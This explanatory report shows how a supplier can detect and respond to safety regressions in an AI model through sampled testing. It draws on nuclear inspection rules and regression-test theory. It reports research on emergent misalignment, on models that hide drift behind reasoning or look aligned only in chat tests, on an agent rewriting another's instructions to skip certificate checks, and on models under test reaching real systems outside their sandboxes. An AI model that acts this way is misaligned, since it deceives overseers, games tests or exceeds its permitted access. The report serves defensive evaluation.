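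For the supplier, a simple version bets that the failure rate is 3% against a normal rate of 1%. Every failure multiplies the money by 3, and every pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. A round with nine failures in 300 turns £1 into about £52, which is well past the limit. (The result is stronger than in the opening comparison because this test takes the 1% as known.)

The drawback is that good rounds shrink the stake. A normal round with three failures multiplies it by about 0.06. After four such rounds, reaching £20 would take four rounds with nine failures each. A CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Other rules make a similar trade. For monthly checks on a lender's risk model, *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) guarantees only an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm.

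Betting on a single rate also works badly if the real rate is different. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) spreads the stake over many possible rates, all above a reference rate that the tester registers in advance. The method's limit on false alarms holds even if the results aren't independent, as long as the chance of failure on each task, given the earlier results, never exceeds the reference rate. This makes the method attractive for test items that resemble each other.

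Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models and checked whether their test could detect the change from toxicity scores of the replies. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected almost 80% of even the mildest changes to one model, Llama 3, and false alarms stayed below 5%. Testers can also set a tolerance so that trivial changes don't count. The test needs replies from both the old and new versions, so the pharmacy, which can't query last month's model, would have to collect the old replies in advance.

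### How small a change a test can find

A test design's minimum detectable change is the smallest change in failure rate that it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. At the conventional two-sided 5% significance level, this is about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to do so 80% of the time. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many items.

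With two separate rounds of 300 items and a normal failure rate of 1%, the company could reliably detect a change only if the rate rose to nearly 5%. To detect a rise to 3%, it would need about 770 items per round. Lower rates require far larger samples, so a researcher who wants to tell 0.4% from 0.9% needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

When both versions answer the same questions, repeated runs help too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives this formula for the minimum detectable change:

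δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/n)

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of times each version answers each one. The σ² terms measure how much each version's results vary when it answers the same question again, and ω² measures how much the real difference between the versions varies from question to question. In the paper's example with 198 questions, increasing K from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Increasing K reduces only the contribution of the σ² terms, so beyond some point only adding new questions helps.

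### Kaplan's study

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied these ideas to models that had changed by a known amount. The study used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which has a reasoning mode that testers can switch on or off, and Llama 3.1 8B, which always answers directly. Kaplan trained copies of both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful from none to all. The copies trained only on correct answers were the baseline, which separated the effect of harmful content from the effect of extra training.

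Three sets of prompts tested the results. The first tested whether the model would turn down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task needed, and the second whether it would accept being stopped or modified. These two sets had 30 questions each, with every question written in six paraphrases. The third had 35 plainly harmful requests. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the replies. Kaplan treated each question, not each paraphrase, as the independent unit.

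Every model answered every question twice, so comparing its two sets of answers showed how much scores vary when the model hasn't changed. On the questions about self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% intervals for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of 40 cases, as many as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, and only 2–16% came from the scoring model. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better scorer.

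The minimum detectable change varied a lot, in percentage points:

| System | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

A test that uses 35 harmful requests could miss a drop of 20 percentage points in the refusal rate.

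Kaplan then measured how far each model had moved towards self-interested answers. The figures are changes in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

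With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful data looked the same as the one trained on correct answers. With reasoning off, the same model gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often. On medical questions it had not seen, it gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without. Its measured internal activity had also moved most of the way towards that of the fully harmful version.

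A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at 75%, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan considered whether the model was planning harm in its reasoning and then giving harmless answers, but the reasoning was about as acceptable as the answers. Two other explanations seem more likely. The harmful training contained no reasoning, so it may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning, or reasoning may allow the original safety training to take effect again. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the change, which fits the first explanation, but that result is less certain.

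The supplier should test with reasoning both on and off if customers or developers can change the setting. An overall score would also have hidden a change in Kaplan's preliminary run, where the average over seven kinds of behaviour fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, while self-interest alone got worse by about 18 points.

The study is limited because both models are small and Kaplan changed them deliberately instead of observing a supplier's updates. For most shares of harmful data, Kaplan did only one training run. Readings of the unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers, which matters for some comparisons with reasoning on. All the questions were chat questions and looked like tests, so a model that deliberately hid its behaviour from testers could have escaped detection. It is unknown whether reasoning hides as much in larger models.

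### Errors in the judge

Most large test programmes use an AI judge to score replies, and judges make mistakes. Kaplan argues that these mistakes matter less for detecting a change between two rounds of testing than for measuring a rate, because the same bias affects both rounds.

Suppose the judge misses a fifth of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. If the true failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, the recorded rate rises from 1.8% to 3.4%. False flags add about 1 point to both recorded rates, so they barely affect the increase, but the misses shrink it from 2 points to 1.6. The recorded rate less than doubles while the true rate triples, so a manager who compares ratios would underestimate the problem.

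The bias doesn't cancel if the judge changes. If an update to the judge raises its false flags from 1% to 3%, the assistant appears to have got worse by about 2 percentage points. The company can guard against this by keeping a few hundred old replies that specialists have labelled and rescoring them with the judge in every round. A few labels will change even if the judge hasn't. Kaplan's scorer gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice. If many labels change in the same direction, the judge has drifted, and the company should rescore the previous round's replies with the new judge before comparing the rounds. This requires keeping the replies from each round.

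Even a stable judge can mislead if the assistant's style changes. If the judge passes dangerous replies that open with a warning, and the new assistant starts adding one every time, the recorded failure rate falls to zero while users get just as much dangerous help as before. Kaplan's scorer had the milder weakness of giving verdicts even on replies that misunderstood the question. Two runs of the unmodified Qwen on different servers seemed to differ by 2.8 points, but excluding those replies reduced the gap to 0.3.

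### Reporting that nothing changed

"No significant change" can mean that the assistant is the same or that the test was too small to detect a change. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how different models use stored memories, handles this well by reporting the smallest difference it could have detected, about 0.033 on its scale. It found a difference of 0.009, which was not significant, and estimated that it would need 10 to 15 times as much data to tell whether a difference that small was real.

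Kaplan reports a bound for each non-significant result. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the change. For Qwen at 75% harmful data with reasoning on, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so any change was probably within 3 points. At 25% with reasoning off, it ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so a fall of 9 points could not be ruled out.

The supplier can do the same with its flips. Suppose a group of 300 items had three failures last time and has four now, with three items newly failing and two newly passing. The failure rate has risen by 0.33 percentage points. The standard error is roughly the square root of the number of flips divided by the number of items, √5/300, or 0.75 points. The 90% interval runs from about −0.9 to +1.6 points, but is only approximate with so few flips. The report should give the 1.6-point bound next to the words "no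 change found", because that rise would take the failure rate from 1% to 2.6%. If no item flips, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the company should instead use the limit of about 1% that 300 clean results support.

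## What to do when a sampled test fails

Suppose a technician checks 20 of the supplier's 200 classifier copies and finds one switched off. The best guess is that about nine of the other 180 are off too. A failure in a sample is evidence about the untested copies, so the supplier first has to decide how much more to test. Engineers have rules for this in nuclear plants and on production lines that the supplier can adapt.

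### Pipe restraints

A snubber is a restraint that lets a pipe move slowly as it heats up but holds it firm in an earthquake. Like the pharmacy's handover, it can be broken for a long time without anyone noticing. The WNP-2 reactor in Washington State had 853 safety-related snubbers, and its specification, published by the NRC (1983), offered several sampling plans. Each was designed to give 95% confidence that at least 90% of the snubbers worked. The table shows two of these plans and a simpler one from another NRC document.

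| Plan | First sample | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% of each type, at least every 18 months | Test another 10% of that type for each failure |
| 37 | 37 snubbers at each refuelling stop | Plot failures against tests on a chart, which shows whether to stop, continue or test the whole group |
| 55 | 55 snubbers at each refuelling stop | Test at least 28 more for each failure, up to a total of 55 × (1 + C/2), where C is the number of failures |

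Twenty-nine tests without a failure would be enough to support the 90% figure under the formula for a run of passes. Starting with a larger sample makes up for letting the crew continue testing after a failure, which gives a bad set of snubbers more chances to pass.

Under the 55 plan, the crew tests about 76 snubbers on average if 1% are faulty, and about 122 if 2% are. Above 3.6%, each extra sample contains at least one more failure on average, so the testing usually spreads to every snubber in the plant.

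Bournia (1981), in *Review of a Draft on Snubber's Technical Specification Visual Inspection*, forwarded a proposal that shows how such a chart works. Commonwealth Edison wanted to test snubbers at its LaSalle plant until the number of failures was no more than 0.0724n − 3.935, where n is the number tested. The crew could stop after 55 tests with no failures, 69 with one or 82 with two. Such charts usually have a second line, and a crew that crosses it must test every snubber. The company left this line out. It argued that bad luck could push a sound group over the line, leading to radiation exposure and lost operating time.

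The cause of a failure can narrow or widen the follow-up testing. Under a specification proposed in an NRC document (1988), staff would consider limiting the extra samples to one type of snubber if only that type had failed. At WNP-2, if a snubber jammed or failed to lock because of a design or manufacturing fault, the crew had to test every snubber of that design that might have the same fault, whatever the sampling plan required. According to an NRC notice, both of the steam generator snubbers that the crew tested at the Palisades plant in 1983 failed to lock because of a machining error in a valve part.

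Unlike rotation, these plans do not ensure that every snubber is tested. At 37 snubbers every 18 months, WNP-2 would have needed about 35 years to test all 853, even without testing any of them twice. The NRC's *Guidelines for Inservice Testing at Nuclear Power Plants* (2020) warn that plants may never test some snubbers during their service life.

### Check valves

Check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, come in smaller groups. If a plant can't test these valves by pumping water through them, the NRC recommends taking apart one valve from each group at each refuelling stop, and a different one next time. If that valve sticks or has broken parts, the crew takes apart all the others in its group before the stop ends. Every valve has to be taken apart at least once in eight years, so a plant that refuels every 18 months and takes apart one valve per group at each stop can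 have at most five valves in a group.

One failure is enough to extend the inspection because the valves must share a manufacturer, model, size and materials, and work under the same conditions. Identical plants can pool their valves. If one plant finds a fault, the other may wait until its next refuelling stop to look for it, unless an evaluation shows that running until then could be unsafe.

### Production lines

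In 1943 Harold Dodge of Bell Labs published an inspection plan for goods coming off a production line one after another. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, the inspector checks every item until a set number in a row have passed, then checks only a fraction of them. If a sampled item is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item until the same number in a row have passed. The standards body ASTM (2011) calls this number the clearance number.

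An inspector can return to sampling much sooner when fewer items are defective. With a clearance number of 50, this takes about 65 items on average if 1% are defective, but about 1,930 if 10% are. According to SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1*, the same plan works for batches, so the supplier could treat a group's 300 items as one batch.

Full inspection also protects the factory's customers, because the inspector removes the defective goods. But testing all 48 behaviour groups doesn't remove dangerous replies from live traffic. To get closer to Dodge's plan, the pharmacy could have its pharmacists respond to a missed handover by reading every conversation in which a word search finds a possible overdose. Once 50 in a row were correct, they could go back to reading one in ten.

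### A rule for the 48 groups

The supplier's groups are less alike than the valves in a group, so one failure shouldn't automatically lead to testing everything. But they share a model and a classifier, and testing them exposes nobody to radiation. A reasonable rule has three steps:

1. Confirm the failure. A specialist checks the scoring and the test set-up, and the company runs 300 new items from the group on both the current version and the previous one.
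2. Test every group that shares the failed group's kind of request or its setting. There are 14 of these: three with the same kind and eleven with the same setting.
3. If a second group fails, test all 48.

A group fails if its failure rate has risen by a statistically significant amount since the group was last tested, after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. For biological weapons, the company might treat any dangerous reply as a failure.

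Suppose the company updates its model between weeks 1 and 2 of the balanced rotation. In week 2, the group for malicious software with tools has 11 new failures and no new passes. Two other tool-use groups passed that week on the updated model. Their results still count, so the second step needs only 12 more groups.

| Step | Groups | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal round | 12 | 3,600 | Malicious software with tools fails |
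| Confirmation | 1 | 600 | 12 failures in 300 on the new version, 2 in 300 on the old one |
| Same kind or setting | 12 | 3,600 | Attacks on power and water with tools fails, with 10 new failures |
| All remaining groups | 24 | 7,200 | Attacks on power and water through the API fails, with 11 new failures |

The extension takes 11,400 tests, or more than three weeks' work at the normal pace. The third failed group shares neither its kind nor its setting with the first, so the company would have missed it if it had stopped at the second step. The normal rotation would have reached that group two weeks later and the second failed group three weeks later. To gain anything from the extension, the company needs enough spare capacity to finish it in a few days, starting with the groups where a fault would do the most harm.

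### Limiting the harm in the meantime

WNP-2's staff had 72 hours to repair or replace a broken snubber and evaluate the equipment it supported. Otherwise they had to declare the whole supported system out of order. The supplier should set a similar deadline in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep a popular product running. It has four main options while it looks for the cause:

| Measure | When it fits | Drawback |
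|---|---|---|
| Rollback to the previous version | The fault followed an update, and the old version passed its tests | Undoes whatever the update fixed; rarely helps against a new attack |
| Tighter filter | The model is at fault and the classifier still works | Blocks more harmless replies |
| Restricted access | The fault affects one setting, such as tool use | Honest users lose a feature |
| Shutdown | The harm is severe and nothing else has been shown to work | Everyone loses the service |

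In the example, rollback is the best choice because it also covers affected groups that the company hasn't found yet. A filter tuned to malicious software might have left the two groups on power and water unprotected. For the most severe harms, the company should act before it has confirmed the failure, since an unnecessary rollback does much less harm than a few days of help with a biological weapon.

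The interim measure needs testing too. The company tests the three failed groups on the rolled-back system, which takes 900 items. If it tightens the filter instead, it also has to run its harmless requests to see how many the filter now blocks. It continues the extended tests on a frozen copy of the faulty version so that it can still learn how far the fault had spread.

The pharmacy has fewer options because it rents the model and can roll back only if the supplier still offers the old version. If it shuts down the assistant, a customer who has overdosed will still need help, so the page should show the number of a poisons helpline instead.

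### Finding the cause

A dangerous reply that reaches the user has got past both the model and the classifier. Nuclear plants face a similar problem when they test two check valves in series as a pair. If the pair leaks, the NRC wants both valves declared inoperable and corrected. The supplier should likewise investigate both safeguards, even if one has obviously got worse.

Suppose the company changed the model, the system prompt and the classifier between the last clean rounds and the failed ones. It reruns the 32 newly failing items from the three groups with one change reversed at a time. It also reruns them on the faulty version, because some items that failed once will pass the second time by luck. Across these 128 runs, 27 items fail again on the faulty version, 26 fail with the old system prompt, 27 with the old classifier and only three with the old model, so the model update is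 the likely cause.

Reading the replies may then suggest why the test failed. If most of them contain working code, the update may have made the model too likely to complete programming tasks. That would also affect requests for fake banking websites, so the company should write more test items for those requests even though the fraud groups passed. This follows the snubber rule for design faults, which has the crew test everything that might share the fault.

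WNP-2's engineers also had to find out whether a broken snubber had harmed the equipment it supported. The supplier can do the equivalent by searching its logs since the update for users who received dangerous help.

### Returning to the normal schedule

*MIL-PRF-2940D*, an American military specification for pressure-gauge snubbers (a different device), prohibits anyone from accepting snubbers after a failed test until the contractor has found the cause, corrected it throughout the lot and repeated the test. The supplier can apply the same conditions before ending its interim measure, using both old and new items in the repeat test. A retrained model is a new version and may need a full retest.

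One clean round is weak evidence of a repair, since a comparison of 300 items misses a tripling of the failure rate more than half the time. WNP-2 was cautious in scheduling visual checks of its snubbers. The next check was due 18 months after a check with no unexplained failures, 12 months after one failure, 6 months after two, and 31 days after eight or more. The interval could shrink at once, but staff could lengthen it by only one step at a time.

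The supplier could test the three repaired groups every week for four weeks, every two weeks for the next four, and then every four weeks as before. Over the eight weeks this adds 3,600 items, as many as in one normal round. As in Dodge's plan, a new failure restarts the count.

The company adds the 32 failed items to its permanent list of old failures, which it runs on every new version but leaves out of the failure rate. Crews at WNP-2 similarly retested failed snubbers in the next test period but did not count those results when calculating further samples.

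### When the test rig was wrong

Sometimes the fault is in the test rig, the software that sends the items and records the replies. If the rig causes false failures, somebody will probably notice when confirming them. False passes are more dangerous because nobody investigates them. The NRC similarly warns that badly calibrated instruments can hide a valve's decline.

Suppose the supplier discovers that, for ten weeks, its rig has sent the API test items with the chat window's system prompt, which contains safety instructions that developers' own prompts often lack. The company tests three API groups a week, so 30 group results no longer count as evidence about the API. The last valid result for each API group is now 10 to 14 weeks old. If groups break at a rate of 0.01 a week, each has about an 11% chance of being broken, and the company should expect one or two of the 12 to be broken. Retesting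 them all takes 3,600 items.

The company has to void results back to the last date when the records show a correct configuration, which may be well before anyone noticed something odd. Results from the other three settings stand if the records show that the rig used the right prompts for them. *MIL-PRF-2940D* is similarly strict, in that earlier results may not count after a failed test unless the contractor can prove that they would be unaffected.

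The failures from those ten weeks are still worth investigating, because if the assistant gave dangerous help despite the extra safety instructions, it would probably do so without them. If the rig had instead left the classifier off, the failures might not occur in the real product, but the passes would still be reassuring. The company also has to redo any comparison that used a void round as its baseline, and recalculate its cumulative sum charts without the void rounds.

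These steps require records of each run. An opinion column in SC Media recommends that outside evaluators record the date, the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the list of targets, the configuration of the model and safeguards, and a reference to the stored evidence. The supplier should add the system prompt, the test items, the raw replies and the version of the AI judge. It should also keep the records for longer than a fault could plausibly go unnoticed. The column warns that logs may have expired by the time anyone needs them.

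The SC Media column responded to incidents in 2026 in which models under test reached real systems outside their test environments. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three such cases. Irregular, a company that runs tests for AI developers, said the incidents its customers had disclosed came from the same problem in one test scenario. A customer may therefore need to hear about a fault found in someone else's test. The columnist wants contracts to require this warning and to let customers ask which of their past runs used the faulty configuration.

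The supplier can also limit how many results it might have to void by running a script before each round to compare the rig's configuration with the live product's. This check could catch a wrong system prompt.

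## Why a small change can alter behaviour nobody retested

Suppose the supplier repairs its three failed groups by training the model on a few hundred extra refusals of requests for malicious software and for help attacking power and water systems. It wants to retest only those three groups and keep the old results for the other 45. Programmers routinely limit retesting in a similar way, and the supplier can do the same after changes to some parts of its system, but not after changes to the model's weights, because every reply depends on them.

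### How programmers decide which tests to skip

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check that the change hasn't broken anything. Running all of them can take days, so programmers often run only some of them. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) shows how to choose them without missing a fault that the full set would have found.

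One method for choosing which tests to rerun treats a program as a flow chart, with a box for each statement and arrows for the possible routes between them. When the tests run on the old version, a tool records which arrows each test follows. After a change, an algorithm compares the old and new charts by following their arrows in parallel. Wherever it reaches a box that differs, it selects every test that followed the arrow into that box.

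Rothermel and Harrold's first example is a procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file with a negative number, which should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. If a programmer adds a line to the branch that handles errors, the method selects only the test with the negative number. The other two never reach that branch, so the new line can't affect them.

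The proof that this is safe depends on three conditions:

- The old version finished every test and gave the right output.
- The expected outputs are still right for the new version.
- The testers run both versions under the same conditions, so that only the code differs.

On seven small programs, the method selected 56% of the tests on average, with a range of 43% to 94%. On a game program of about 49,000 lines, it selected only 4.8%, probably because each test tried one command and most changes affected few commands.

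Just spot-checking the changed code is much weaker. In one faulty version of a text-replacement program, 4,658 of the 5,542 tests ran the changed code, but only three revealed the fault. A tester who picked one of the 4,658 at random would have had a 0.064% chance of finding it.

### Every request uses the changed weights

The method does not reduce the number of tests to rerun when every test runs the changed code. For example, if the programmer adds a check at the start of the averaging procedure, the method selects all three tests because they all run that check.

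A change to a model's weights is like that. The model passes the conversation through its layers of weights to produce each word of a reply, so a request about nerve agents goes through the same weights that the supplier adjusted for malicious software. (Some models send each word through only a few of many sub-networks, but all words pass through the other layers, and a long reply uses many of the sub-networks.) The results of all 14,400 of the supplier's test items therefore depend on the update, even if it altered only a small fraction of the weights.

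The supplier could ask a language model which tests seem relevant to the update. Some automatic programming tools select tests this way, but *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such tools, calls the practice unsound. The model may leave out a test that would have revealed a fault, or include an irrelevant one that leads the tool to reject a good repair.

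*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) offers a more careful substitute. The researchers divide the tests of a code-repairing assistant into slices. Like behaviour groups, slices should contain similar items that mostly pass or mostly fail together. After a change, the researchers run a few items from every slice and look at how the assistant worked, for example whether it kept jumping between reading, editing and testing code. They then rank the slices by how likely each is to have got worse. This ranking found damaged slices sooner than a random order did.

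The supplier could use such a ranking to decide which groups to test first, but not which to skip, since the ranking is only a prediction. Muse and colleagues also tested this kind of ranking only on code repair, where the assistant leaves a long record of its steps, whereas a refusal may be a single sentence.

### Parts that the supplier can test separately

Some safeguards are ordinary code outside the model. For example, when the model outputs a command to run a program, the software first checks whether the customer has permission. Changing the model's weights cannot alter that check, so the supplier can test it for every tool and type of customer, then repeat those tests only when somebody edits the code involved.

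A keyword filter also allows dependency analysis. Suppose the supplier adds a chemical's name to the filter's blocklist. The supplier can search the saved replies to its 14,400 items for that name. If 90 replies contain it, the addition can change only those 90 results and anything later in the same conversations.

*Chronicle* (2026) applies the idea to the code around an agent, a model that acts through tools. It records the model's replies and the tools' results during a failure, then plays them back to a new version of the surrounding code. This removes the model's randomness and restores the controlled conditions that Rothermel and Harrold need. For six recorded failures, a complete replay reproduced the original run in all 20 repetitions without calling the model. But six failures is a small sample, and recorded replies can't show what a new model would have written.

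An unchanged safeguard can also start to fail because something around it has changed. The keyword filter gives the same verdict on the same text after a model update, but the new model may describe a dangerous synthesis without using any of the listed words. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. After a model update, the supplier therefore has to test the filter on the new model's replies as well as on the old test file.

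### What fine-tuning can do to other behaviour

The supplier's repair is an example of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, as Kaplan recounts. Models from 2023 are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how much a current model's safety training would weaken. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) still cites it, alongside newer evidence that the experience an AI system accumulates in use can also weaken its safety.

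Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave on unrelated questions, for instance by asserting that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as teaching material.

The effect can be too small for an ordinary test to detect. According to Kaplan, Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. Asking for answers in a structured data format doubled the rate. If the supplier's failure rate rose from 0.07% to 0.68% in every group, a group of 300 items would have about two failures on average and a 13% chance of having none, and few groups would raise an alarm. Over all 48 groups, though, the company would see about 98 failures instead of ten, which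 would be hard to miss. This is a reason to retest every group after fine-tuning and pool the results.

Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code had relatively little effect on the Qwen 2.5 models, but Nghiem and colleagues later made a model from the same family misaligned by training it on bad medical advice. So a model that changes little after training on one kind of data may still become misaligned after training on another.

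*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and misalignment was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters. It also found that models learned their new task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early prevented misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the gain on the task. But small models are not necessarily safe, since Kaplan's two models had 8 and 9 billion parameters and both changed clearly after training on harmful medical advice.

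Other researchers doubt how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it while repeatedly making models misaligned and then training them to behave again. Both steps depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little corrective training quickly restores good behaviour, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the replies. This matters for the supplier's own repair, because a model that has only learned to give short answers may look as if it has learned to refuse.

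The damage is also uneven. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. The researchers also warn that common tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

If the supplier could predict which groups a given update would damage, it could retest only those. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before any fine-tuning. They could partly predict from this how well aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. The supplier might use such predictions to order its groups for retesting, as with the slices. The pharmacy can't, because it has no access to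 the model's internal activity.

A repair may also work in some settings but not others. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on coding exercises during training and became misaligned well beyond coding. As Kaplan describes it, further safety training on chat-style prompts made the model look aligned in chat tests, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. If the supplier's few hundred extra refusals are all chat messages, the tool-use groups need testing most.

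Most of these experiments used deliberately harmful training data, whereas the supplier's refusals are harmless. There is less evidence on how often harmless fine-tuning causes trouble. Qi and colleagues' result is one example, and Nghiem and colleagues found that long training on harmless instructions made models more likely to flatter users. Training on refusals could make the assistant refuse too often, so the company should rerun its harmless test requests as well.

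### Prompts, precision, merging and new models

Changing the system prompt does not alter the weights, but the model reads the prompt at the start of every conversation. In the flow chart, this is another change on the path of every test. The effect can be large, as Anthropic's Siren test showed.

A single instruction can also affect tasks other than the one that prompted it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one AI agent rewrote another's instructions to improve its test scores. Some of the test tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally reject. The first agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. The researchers had planted the faulty tasks, so the experiment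 shows that this can happen, but not how often.

Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory and computing power. Rothermel and Harrold describe a close parallel in ordinary software, where a Fortran program can fail merely because somebody changes a variable from a 16-byte number to an 8-byte one. In that case, the basic version of their method selects every test that enters the affected procedure. Kübler and colleagues measured a small loss of accuracy in language models with a less precise working memory. However, a model could keep its accuracy while its refusals got worse, or the reverse.

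Developers can also merge two models by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them. Both original models may have passed every test, but nobody has tested the merged weights. The dependency argument is enough to justify a full retest.

Replacing the whole model is the largest change. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) compared seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt by hand through the website three to five times. Functions for authentication and database queries remained stable across models, but tasks that required JSON, a standard data format, often broke. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in unrequested information.

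The pattern supports testing risk categories separately, but the study is small. With about eight prompts per category, even a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%. The models also differed in size and price, so switching between them was a bigger change than most updates. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day, which could be due to an unannounced change or to chance. None of the prompts tested whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

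### How much a good record counts after a change

Suppose a group has passed test after test for a year, and then the supplier updates the model. It seems wasteful to ignore that record, but if the update damaged the group, the old passes describe a system that no longer exists. Littlewood and colleagues worked out what the record is worth to an assessor who has just two beliefs:

- How reliable the old system was. For example, the supplier is 95% confident that it failed on no more than 1% of requests in this group.
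- How likely the new system is to be no worse. Suppose the supplier is 90% confident of this.

They also assume that both systems do the same job for the same mix of requests, and that the tests are independent and represent real use.

The first belief may be wrong 5% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so both are right at least 85% of the time. In those cases, the new system fails on at most 1% of requests. Nothing in the two beliefs limits how bad it might be in the other 15%, so a cautious assessor has to allow for a system that fails every time. The expected failure rate could then be as high as

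0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 100% ≈ 15.9%

A year of good results therefore supports very little until the company tests the new version. But a few tests are enough to rule out total failure, and their formula gives a much lower limit on the expected failure rate as the passes accumulate:

| Passes on the new version | 0 | 10 | 60 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confident that it is no worse | 15.9% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.02% |
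| 50% confident that it is no worse | 55% | – | 1.5% | 1.1% |

The lower row matters because the 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified this belief, and they suggest 50% as a cautious figure for a programmer who has fixed a bug. For a behaviour group that the update wasn't meant to affect, a slight improvement and a slight decline may be about equally likely. After 60 passes, the choice makes little difference.

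The limit never falls below 1%, however many tests the new version passes, because the old system may have been exactly that bad and the new one no better. Littlewood and colleagues can get below 1% if the assessor allows some chance that the old system had no faults, but Bensalem and colleagues reject that assumption for learned models.

The supplier also can't treat an expected failure rate of 1.1% as confidence that the rate is below 1%. Because its belief about the old system concerns the 1% target and not a lower rate, no number of passes can raise its worst-case confidence above the original 85%. To support a 95% confidence limit of 1%, the supplier needs about 300 passes on the new version, with or without the record.

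Even if an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, it is too optimistic to start from what is known about the old system's failure rate and simply update that with the new test results. If the old system was already excellent, the new one may be no better, so good results shouldn't move the assessor's estimate beyond the old system's level as fast as this calculation does. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the cautious estimate after 100,000 passes is about three times as high as the one from this method.

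### Which changes allow a partial retest

The answer for each kind of change depends on whether the supplier can tell which test items the change could affect.

| Change | What to retest | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permission, or other code outside the model | Tests that run the changed code, plus a few complete conversations | Strong: a proof, if its conditions hold |
| New word in a keyword filter | Saved replies that contain the word | Strong for the filter's own verdicts |
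| System prompt | All 48 groups, at first with fewer items | Moderate: large effects in a few experiments |
| Quantization | All 48 groups, at first with fewer items | Moderate: careful measurements, but of accuracy |
| Fine-tuning | All 48 groups in full | Strong that damage can spread, weak on how often it does |
| Merging | All 48 groups in full | The dependency argument alone |
| New model | All 48 groups in full | Strong: OpenAI's failure rates moved in opposite directions between versions |

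So the supplier can't keep its old results for the 45 groups it didn't repair. It can test the three repaired groups first, then the rest of the tool-use groups, but it has to test all 48 before it has a complete set of results for the new version.

For a new system prompt or a quantized model, the company could start with 60 items in each group, or 2,880 in total, which is less than a normal week's testing. If the change makes 10% of requests succeed in one group, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of that group's 60 items will fail. If only 3% succeed, the chance is 84%. With a normal failure rate of 0.1%, about three unaffected groups would also have a failure. The company would then run the full 300 items in every group that had one.

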